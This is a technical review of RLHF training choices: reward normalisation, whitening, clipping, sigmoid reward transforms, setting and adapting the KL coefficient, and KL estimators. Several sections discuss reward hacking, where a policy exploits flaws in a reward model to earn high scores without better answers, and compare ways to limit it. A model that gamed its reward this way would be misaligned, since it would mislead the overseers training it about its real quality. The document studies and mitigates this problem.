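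*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards of the answers sampled for each prompt to increase their variance, and infers from the theorem of Razin and colleagues that training must become faster. This doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only a minimum training time, and lowering the minimum doesn't guarantee that the actual time falls. *MMR1* gives a more useful bound. For REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty, on the grounds that it only rescales constants. *MMR1* uses the variance to choose which prompts to train on, which leaves the rewards unchanged and so preserves their balance with the KL penalty on each prompt.

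## Normalising the reward before PPO sees it

Most implementations adjust the reward model's scores before PPO uses them. Common methods subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, clip extreme values or pass the scores through a function that flattens out. They differ in which responses they use to compute the mean and standard deviation, and in whether they adjust the scores before or after applying the KL penalty.

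The order matters because dividing the score alone changes its balance with the penalty. Write $\mu$ and $s$ for the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\ell$ for an answer's log-ratio. If the code whitens the score and then subtracts the penalty, the total reward is

$$\frac{r-\mu}{s} - \beta\,\ell \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\big(r - \mu - \beta s\,\ell\big)$$

Apart from the overall factor and the constant, this is the original reward with a KL coefficient of βs instead of β. With a standard deviation of 3, a nominal β of 0.05 acts like 0.15 on the raw scores. Whitening the sum of score and penalty divides both by the same number, so their relative weight doesn't change. Whitening the advantages also preserves it, because they already include the penalty.

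Whitening the score before subtracting the KL penalty puts β in units of standard deviations of the score per nat of KL divergence, so a given β transfers better between reward models. The drawback is that the optimal policy changes if $s$, the standard deviation used for whitening, changes during training.

### Setting the scale and zero point once

The simplest recipe computes the mean and standard deviation before PPO starts. Ziegler and colleagues took them from the reference model's answers to the training prompts:

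$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}{s_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

They subtracted the KL penalty after normalising the reward. They said they normalised it to keep the reward model's scale consistent across training. In some experiments they collected new comparisons while PPO was running and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting with a new random output layer. Without normalisation, the reward scale could have jumped at every retraining, changing the effective strength of the penalty.

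The mean and standard deviation stay fixed between retrainings of the reward model, so the best policy doesn't change either. The average score rises above zero as the policy improves, and the critic has to track that rise. Subtracting a single mean also leaves offsets that differ between prompts. These offsets inflate the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the differences between answers to the same prompt.

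A more modest method corrects only the reward's zero point. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, including its rule that human-written summaries should score zero on average. They computed the mean reward of those summaries and subtracted it from the bias of the reward model's output layer. A critic initialised from this model inherits the correction. InstructGPT also shifted its rewards so that demonstrations averaged zero.

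Training fixed the zero point of the reward models in this reproduction only loosely. Across four random seeds, the 2.8-billion-parameter models had a mean validation score of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. The spread of scores within a model was much more stable, at 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds. This is expected, because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains the scale of the scores but not their offset. The spread did vary with model size, reaching 1.9 at 6.9 billion parameters. Centring does not remove such differences, and Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 for every size, so the penalty relative to the spread of scores was about 40% stronger for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the 6.9-billion one.

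In theory, an offset doesn't affect the best policy, but it matters if the code also assigns fixed rewards. The reproduction gives −1 to any summary that lacks an end marker, because the reward model learned to score an answer only at that marker. This is a penalty only if ordinary summaries score above −1. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two summaries from the smallest fine-tuned model, so under that reward model, failing to finish would have earned a higher reward than either summary. A constant below almost all the scores of finished answers would be safer. Centring puts demonstrations at zero only on average, and the human-written summaries of the same two posts scored −1.7 and 1.3.

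### Log-odds and whitening in Llama 2

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, PPO used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. These scores lie between 0 and 1 because they have passed through a sigmoid, another name for the logistic function. The code reverses that step and whitens the result:

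$$\tilde r = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal on a scale from 0 to 1, but their log-odds differ by 2.3. Undoing the sigmoid therefore restores large differences between answers that already score well.

Meta applies the KL penalty after whitening the scores. *Llama 2* gives two reasons for whitening, greater stability and a proper balance with the penalty, but no comparison with a run that omits it. The second reason follows from the algebra above. Meta used β = 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Since the whitened scores have a standard deviation of 1, an improvement of one standard deviation offsets 100 nats of divergence at β = 0.01 and 200 at β = 0.005, so both penalties are light.

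Whitening the combined scores does not put the two reward models on a common scale. If the helpfulness scores spread twice as widely as the safety scores, then relative to the score, the penalty is half as strong on ordinary prompts as on risky ones. Whitening each model's scores separately would correct this but would require keeping two sets of statistics.

### Running statistics and clipping

The recipe that Zheng and colleagues recommend keeps a running record of past rewards, normalises each new reward by the recorded mean and standard deviation, and cuts off the result at a limit δ:

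$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \mu_{\mathrm{run}}}{s_{\mathrm{run}}},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

The KL penalty comes afterwards, so this recipe also changes the balance between the two.

One study compared several treatments of the reward on a 7-billion-parameter policy, using about 28,000 queries, mostly related to helpfulness, in batches of 128. It tracked the reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the length of the answers and their perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation barely changed the training curves, while normalising and clipping it made training more stable.

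With δ = 0.3, the run was stable only for a time. The metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues expect longer training to lead to pattern collapse. With looser limits, the policy moved further from its starting point and reached higher rewards in the second half of the run, but they warn that higher rewards do not mean people would prefer its answers. They advise combining a loose limit with other constraints, above all a KL penalty.

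If the scores are normally distributed, about three quarters of them lie beyond the limit of 0.3 standard deviations, so most answers receive either +0.3 or −0.3. The reward then reflects little more than whether an answer scores above or below the recent average. That average rises as the policy improves its scores, so the policy can always gain by scoring higher than before. This may be why clipping slowed the drift without stopping it. Clipping limits how much one answer can contribute to an update, but it sets no fixed level above which further gains are no longer rewarded.

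Tight clipping of the normalised advantages had a similar stabilising effect, but the limit was harder to choose. Combining methods also caused problems, because adjusting the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. Two combinations did converge. One divided the rewards by their running standard deviation and clipped the critic's loss, and the other normalised and clipped both rewards and advantages. Dividing the rewards can therefore be useful in some set-ups, even though it did nothing by itself.

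Zheng and colleagues point out that this result contrasts with the simulated robots, where reward scaling was among the most useful adjustments. Differences between the two settings suggest some explanations, though no one has tested them in these experiments. The language model's rewards may have needed little rescaling. In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, reward-model scores had a standard deviation of 1 to 2, and the critic that Zheng and colleagues trained started with predictions on roughly the right scale.

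This comparison may also have left out the KL penalty, since Zheng and colleagues introduce it afterwards as a separate constraint. Without the penalty, multiplying the reward by a constant has little effect on the policy's steps, because there is no penalty to weigh the reward against and Adam removes most of the change in scale.

The most plausible explanation is that the runs failed in different ways. On the robots, the reward was the true objective and PPO was optimising it poorly. In the language model runs, the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. Dividing a flawed reward by a constant doesn't change which answers score highest, whereas clipping at least reduces how much extra reward those answers receive.

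### Whitening the token rewards

The code that Ziegler and colleagues released contains another kind of normalisation, which Huang and colleagues treat as optional. It acts on the reward of every token in a minibatch, after the KL penalty has entered. The code subtracts the mean of these token rewards, divides by their standard deviation and then adds the mean back:

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{s} + \mu \;=\; \frac{r_t}{s} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

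The recipe divides both the score and the penalty by $s$, so β still sets the same trade-off between them. The scaling controls the overall size of the rewards, and thus of the critic's targets.

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without whitening, and used GPT-3.5 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower win rate seems to come mostly from length. Since GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries, this is weak evidence that whitening reduces quality, but there was also no sign that it helped.

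The last term of the formula could account for the shorter summaries. It adds the same amount to every token, so the total reward depends on the length of the answer, provided the code doesn't also add it to the padding after the answer ends. Suppose every answer has 50 tokens, scores 2 and incurs no penalty. The mean token reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so each token receives an extra −0.10. Ten more tokens lower the total reward as much as a 0.29-point drop in the original score. If the scores were negative, the extra term would be positive and longer answers would receive more reward. This explanation is inferred from the formula, and the experiment didn't test it. Dividing by $s$ without subtracting and restoring the mean would avoid the effect.

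### Rewards that level off

Except for clipping, these recipes are all linear in the score, so they can change how strong the KL penalty is but not the relative sizes of two improvements in score. Other recipes are designed to give a smaller reward for improving an answer that already scores well.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transformation from a definition of success. They call an answer good if it would be preferred to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The ideal policy would behave as if it sampled from the reference model and kept only good answers, which means weighting each answer's original probability by its probability of being good. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective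 weights answers by the exponential of the reward over β. At β = 1, the two agree if the reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Other values of β make the weighting stronger or weaker.

This function is nearly a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference answer, and it flattens towards zero above that answer. If one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 10 with raw scores and by 1.01 with transformed scores. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between two such answers and that a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably.

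A nonlinear transformation needs a reference for each prompt because an offset shared by all of a prompt's scores no longer cancels out. Adding 5 to every score, for example, would move all the answers onto the flat part of the curve. For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on a stock refusal.

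They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several KL coefficients and compared the results at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. It also produced fewer answers with very low or very high scores. The policy relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, both of which the reward models favoured. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid did not change performance, as theory predicts for an offset, while applying the log-sigmoid without centring reduced performance. The transformed reward also needed a smaller β to reach the same divergence, so anyone adopting it has to retune β.

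The transformation also offers a way to combine reward models. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The raw log-odds have the same total for both answers. The transformed rewards are logarithms of the probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, the balanced answer is 1.8 times as likely to beat the reference on both.

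### A bounded reward, and a comparison of recipes

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm, which bounds the reward on both sides:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

The reference answers $y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ come from the reference model. The result is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer. By default the method uses ten reference answers per prompt, though one was enough for good performance. The curve is steepest where the policy starts, since the policy's first answers score about as well as the reference model's.

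Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, with PPO on several versions of the same reward. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers against those of the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions. The win rates are adjusted for length, and the starting model stands at 50% by definition:

| Reward given to PPO | Win rate | Average length |
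|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid, centred on reference answers | 70.8% | 1,207 |

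Standardising the reward by running statistics gave no protection, probably because the moving average and the clipping window rise with the policy's scores, so the reward never levels off. The sigmoid's reference point is set by the reference model and doesn't move as the policy's scores rise.

The comparison favours the sigmoid because the reported KL coefficient is 0.005 in all the experiments, even though the transformed rewards differ in scale. Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so relative to the reward's spread, the penalty is at least twice as strong for the sigmoid as for standardised scores. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate with the raw reward. Part of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty, and the same could be true of min-max rescaling. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing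 policies at equal divergence, which may also help explain why the log-sigmoid did so much better in their experiments.

Bounding the reward also steadied the critic's loss. Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when every token's reward is below 1 in absolute value. The theorem explains little, because the limit is one million at their discount factor of 0.999 and there is no limit at γ = 1. A simpler and more informative argument is that a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, whatever the reward model produces, although this excludes the KL terms.

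The sigmoid also helped some other models. On a second dataset, the raw reward caused Gemma2-9B's win rate to fall to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed a little later, while both stayed stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from the Gemma2-2B runs and preferred the trained policy's answer 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improved a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays near its best for longer, so it matters less when training stops.

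The sigmoid barely rewards improvement at the other end of the scale, where answers score far below the reference. An answer that scores 6 below the reference has a reward of 0.002, and improving it by one point raises that only to 0.007. The same improvement would raise a log-sigmoid reward by almost a full point. If many of the starting policy's answers are much worse than the reference answers, PPO will get little signal from improving them.

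### One batch under three recipes

Suppose a reward model's scores on past answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then scores a batch of eight answers, and one gets an 8 because it exploits a flaw in the model. The scores in this batch have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.81.

| Score | Whitened within the batch | Running statistics, clipped at ±2 | Sigmoid, reference answer at 0 |
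|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.89 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| −1.0 | −0.71 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | −0.53 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.0 | −0.36 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 8.0 | 2.49 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Whitening within the batch shrinks the differences between the seven ordinary answers to about a third and leaves the outlier far ahead. If the KL penalty is applied after whitening, the outlier makes it 2.8 times as strong relative to the ordinary scores, which raises the effective β for every other answer in the batch. The penalty returns to its usual strength in the next batch if that batch has no outlier.

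Running statistics avoid this because one score barely changes an average over thousands. The ordinary answers keep their scores, and the outlier leads the next-best answer by 0.5 instead of 6.5. The sigmoid reduces that lead to 0.18 but also compresses the range of ordinary scores from 3 to 0.64.

If these are the only possible answers to one prompt and the reference model gives each a probability of 12.5%, then at β = 1 the best policy gives the outlier 99.6% of the probability with raw scores, 70% with batch whitening, 40% with clipping and 19% with the sigmoid. At β = 0.1, the outlier gets 79% even with the sigmoid, because the smaller coefficient magnifies what remains of its lead. Clipping and the sigmoid would also lower the probability of an answer that deserved its score of 8, so it is worth reading some of the highest-scoring answers before choosing a limit.

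## Choosing the KL coefficient and keeping it in range

Published KL coefficients (β) range from 0.001 to 1, but they can't be meaningfully compared directly because the effect of β depends on the reward scale. The reward's standard deviation divided by β is easier to compare between runs. This ratio is the KL divergence, in nats, at which the penalty cancels a reward gain of one standard deviation.

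The table gives this figure for runs with reward models and for runs on tasks with checkable answers, where a program typically awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) and *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) each tried several coefficients on mathematics problems of this kind. *ARMOR* also cites the coefficient that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1.

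| Run | Standard deviation of the reward | β | Nats per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 1 (whitened) | 0.01 | 100 |
| *Llama 2*, larger models | 1 (whitened) | 0.005 | 200 |
| Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.4 | 0.05 | 28 |
| Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.9 | 0.05 | 38 |
| Fu and colleagues, sigmoid reward | at most 0.5 | 0.005 | at most 100 |
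| Shah and colleagues | at most 0.5 | 0.05 to 1 | at most 10 to 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 (standardised for each prompt) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, *ARMOR* | 1 (standardised for each prompt) | 0.001 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Shah and colleagues' lightest penalty uses the same β as the summarisation models, 0.05, but is about three times as heavy as the penalty on those models. The figures for R1 and *ARMOR* are only roughly comparable with the rest, because the penalty in those runs was part of the loss instead of the reward.

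Suppose a policy writes 200-token answers, and each token adds 0.05 nats of KL divergence on average. The divergence for an answer is then 10 nats, and at β = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.5 reward units. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is half a standard deviation, which is enough to restrain the policy, but if the standard deviation is 5, the penalty is only a tenth of it and too small to restrain the policy much.

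### Measure the spread first, then set β

The first step in tuning should be to sample about eight answers per prompt from the reference model, score them, and compute the standard deviation of the rewards within each prompt, which excludes offsets between prompts. If $s$ is the typical standard deviation across prompts, one can either divide the reward by $s$ or leave the reward unchanged and set β as a multiple of $s$. In both cases, $s$ should stay fixed for the whole run.

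A rough calculation then links β to a budget of nats. If the reference model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best policy's scores follow the same distribution shifted upwards by $s^2/\beta$, and the KL divergence is

$$D = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2D}}$$

A budget of 10 nats gives β ≈ 0.22$s$ and an average gain of about 4.5 standard deviations. At β = 0.05$s$ the formula gives 200 nats and a gain of 20 standard deviations. Real scores are not normally distributed that far into the tail, so we can mainly conclude from the second result that the best policy is further from the reference policy than most runs get.

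The formula is therefore best used to set the upper end of a sweep. For a budget of 10 nats, one could try 0.22$s$, 0.07$s$ and 0.02$s$ in short runs, then plot quality against KL divergence for each. People or a judge that took no part in training must rate quality, since a weaker penalty usually raises the reward-model score whether or not the answers improve. Ziegler and colleagues showed the trade-off with a known true reward, a classifier's log-odds that a text was positive, so they could estimate the best reward attainable at each divergence and compare PPO's policies with it. Policies that moved further from the original model scored higher and wrote less natural text.

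Retraining the reward model changes $s$, so β needs checking again afterwards. β also needs checking again if the usual answer length changes.

### Long answers pay more

Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an answer's KL divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences. The reward model, however, gives one score regardless of the answer's length. At 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.5 reward units for a 200-token answer and 2 for an 800-token answer. Each extra token adds 0.0025 to the penalty on average, so a policy that can drop 100 tokens without lowering its score gains 0.25.

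A budget in nats depends on length for the same reason. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. At that rate, a 200-token answer would have a divergence of about 67 nats. If answers grow longer during training, as they often do when the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the total divergence rises even if the divergence per token barely changes. Logging both figures shows whether a rise in the total comes from longer answers or from more drift per token.

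### Adjusting β to hold a target

Because runs with equal β but different random seeds could end at different divergences, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence in some experiments and let β vary. After measuring the current divergence, their controller computes a relative error, limits it to 20% in either direction, and adjusts β in proportion:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t), \qquad K_\beta = 0.1$$

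If the KL divergence is too high, the controller raises β, which pulls the policy back. It also corrects for a badly chosen starting β. If the reward scale triples, β can triple too, restoring the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

With these constants, β can rise by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates and a tenfold increase takes at least 116. That is a small part of a run of about 1,950 updates (2 million answers in batches of 1,024). But it is too slow if the policy diverges sharply from the reference model within 20 updates, because β would have risen by less than 50%. Because the error is limited, the correction is also the same whether the divergence is twice the target or ten times the target.

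At the start of a run, the divergence is zero, well below any target, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence reaches the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value. The policy will then probably overshoot the target, and β will need about another 100 updates to recover. Starting the controller only once the divergence is near the target, or setting a floor for β, would avoid this.

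Using a controller still requires choosing a target divergence. If the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model within 8 nats, holding the divergence at 8 nats won't prevent it. Changing β during training also changes which policy is optimal, so the penalised reward at step 500 does not measure the same thing as at step 100. Logging β is useful because a steady rise while the divergence stays level means that an increasingly strong penalty is needed to keep the policy from moving further away.

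### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

In standard PPO, the KL penalty is part of each token's reward, so no gradient passes through the log-ratio. GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic, instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it. The advantages then don't include the penalty, so whitening them rescales the reward model's score but not the penalty, which changes their relative weight.

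The two placements also give different gradients. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so a change in the policy affects it in two ways: the policy samples different answers, and the estimate for any given answer changes. For an estimate $k$, Shah and colleagues write the full gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]$$

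Putting the estimate in the reward gives the term with $k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Putting it in the loss gives only the term with $\nabla_\theta k$, because automatic differentiation cannot follow the sampling. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator. Write $q$ for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Three estimators are in common use:

$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

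The plain log-ratio, $k_1$, has the right average but is noisy, and it can be negative for a single answer. $k_3$ also has the right average, but it is never negative and usually varies less, which is why GRPO uses it. The average of $k_2$ is off, but the error is small when the policy and the reference model are close.

An example with two answers shows how each one affects the gradient. The reference model gives answers A and B 50% probability each, while the policy gives A 80% and B 20%. The parameter is the log-odds of A, so a positive gradient means that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The last column describes the runs of Shah and colleagues.

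| Penalty | Expected gradient | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.22 | |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.22 | Stable, best scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.22 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.08 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.30 | Stable, lower scores |

Adding $k_1$ to the loss does not keep the policy close to the reference model. The reference model's probability drops out of the gradient, and the rest of the gradient from $k_1$ averages to zero, so the term only adds noise.

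With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Answer B is now rarer than it was under the reference model, so the penalty should make it more likely. The log-ratio would do this, because its value for B is −0.92, which acts as a bonus. But $k_3$ for B is 0.58, a penalty six times as large as the one for A, which makes B rarer still. Adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss corrects the error, because the gradients of the two terms, −0.08 and 0.30, add up to the correct value of 0.22.

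### How much the bias matters in practice

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with RLOO, at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At β = 0.05, they compared the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen, $k_1$ in the reward did better by 6% in relative terms on mathematics and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the margins were 16% on mathematics and under 4% on the sciences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on post-training, recommends keeping the penalty in the reward and cites a large advantage on unfamiliar tasks, but in these experiments only Qwen showed a large advantage on the sciences.

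However, the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under the two methods. In the two-answer example, $k_3$ in the loss pulls about a third harder than the exact penalty. Scores fell as β rose with either method, so some of the gap may come from a difference in penalty strength. Shah and colleagues also examined entropy and how well the policy still covered the reference model's answers, but neither explained the result. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would be more informative.

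In expectation, $k_3$ in the loss minimises a different divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, with the two models swapped. Tang and Munos showed in small experiments that the policy then converges to a different optimum:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{rev}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets 71% of the probability at β = 1, close to the 73% under the usual penalty. At β = 0.1 it gets 95%, where the usual penalty would give it 99.995%. The swapped penalty does not let the worse answer vanish so quickly. For whole answers made of tokens, the correspondence is looser, because the tokens before each step still come from the policy.

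*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the policy is far from the reference model. If the policy makes a sample 20 times as likely as the reference model does, $k_1$ in the reward weights the gradient by 3.0. With $k_3$ in the loss, the weight is 0.95 and can never exceed 1, so the pull towards the reference model hardly grows as the policy drifts further. For a sample 20 times less likely, the weights are −3.0 with $k_1$ and −19 with $k_3$. The policy rarely generates such samples, but a single one can produce a very large update with $k_3$.

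Liu and colleagues also prove that $k_2$ in the loss has the same expected gradient as $k_1$ in the reward, provided the answers come from the current policy. Their proof treats a whole answer as one action, so the equivalence fails in most code, which sums the loss over tokens. Tang and Munos point out that a loss on each token ignores how that token affects the divergence of later ones. For example, an opening phrase may lead the policy into text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. A penalty in the reward discourages that phrase because the return from each token includes the penalties that follow, but a token-level loss does not.

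This also explains the effect on length. Ending an answer early avoids all later penalties, but the policy learns to do so only when those penalties are part of the return. According to *ARMOR*, work on reasoning often puts the penalty in the loss to avoid punishing long answers.

Reusing a batch in PPO adds another bias, because the answers then come from an older policy. When the penalty is in the reward, the probability ratio in PPO's objective partly corrects for this. Code that puts the penalty in the loss commonly omits the correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a fix that multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the current to the old probability. Because that ratio depends on the current policy, differentiating the product also restores the missing gradient term, at least for each token considered separately. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*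 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out which weighting each form of the penalty needs.

Other architectures can change which estimator works best. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ on diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right and whose answer probabilities are hard to compute exactly. Errors in the log-probability passed through the exponential in $k_3$ and caused sudden spikes in the gradient. The $k_1$ estimate fell far below zero as the policy drifted, and only $k_2$ stayed smooth.

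For ordinary PPO, $k_1$ in the reward is the sensible default. In the libraries veRL and SkyRL, this requires two settings, one to put the KL term in the reward and one to select $k_1$. In OpenRLHF, it means selecting $k_1$ and leaving the KL loss off. For plotting the divergence, $k_3$ is often better because it is less noisy. Liu and colleagues warn that $k_3$ can become unreliable when the policy and reference model differ a lot, so a sudden jump is worth checking against $k_1$.

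### Clipping the log-ratio

One unusual answer can disrupt a batch even when the KL estimator is correct. At β = 0.05, a log-ratio of 80 nats subtracts 4 from the reward, which in many runs is more than the range of ordinary scores. Some implementations therefore limit the log-ratio before using it.

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes how AlpacaFarm, a framework for testing RLHF methods, replaces negative estimates with zero. This reduces the noise but introduces a bias. In the two-answer example, the clamp removes the bonus for answer B. The penalty's gradient falls from 0.22 to 0.08, about a third of its proper strength. The measured divergence doubles from 0.19 to 0.38 nats, so someone reading the log would think the policy had moved further than it had.

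A symmetrical limit, which cuts the log-ratio off at −τ and τ, is the subject of Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They ask how far the penalised reward measured on $n$ prompts with $K$ answers each can lie from its true value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is, with probability at least 1 − α, no more than

$$(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2nK}}\right)$$

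At β = 0.05, raising τ from 10 to 100 increases the leading factor from 2 to 11. A tight limit therefore keeps the estimate steady, but it also changes the objective, and sampling more answers does not remove the resulting error. More answers per prompt also cannot make up for too few prompts, because increasing $K$ shrinks only one of the two square roots in the other factor.

The bound is theoretical and does not describe how training behaves. In a training run, the more immediate problem is that the penalty stops growing beyond the limit. With τ = 20, an answer at 25 nats and one at 60 nats incur the same penalty, so it no longer restrains the policy on the answers that have drifted furthest. Long answers are also more likely to exceed the limit. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer reaches 10 nats, while an 800-token answer reaches 40. The limit should be well above the log-ratios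 of ordinary answers, so that it affects only outliers.

### What the penalty cannot do

The KL divergence is an average, so a rare but serious fault hardly affects it. Suppose the policy gives 99% of its answers exactly as the reference model would and spends the remaining 1% on a single answer that had a probability of one in a billion under the reference model. The divergence is only 0.15 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is less than 0.01 reward units, so the policy gains overall if that answer earns just 1 extra unit from a flaw in the reward model. Tang and colleagues bound the risk from reward-model errors using an amplification factor based on squared probability ratios, which is about 316 in this example. It is therefore worth reading the answers with the largest log-ratios even when the average divergence is low.

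Raising β does not always prevent a decline either. In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until just before its results on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, began to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the reference model. Setting β to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1 the model stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

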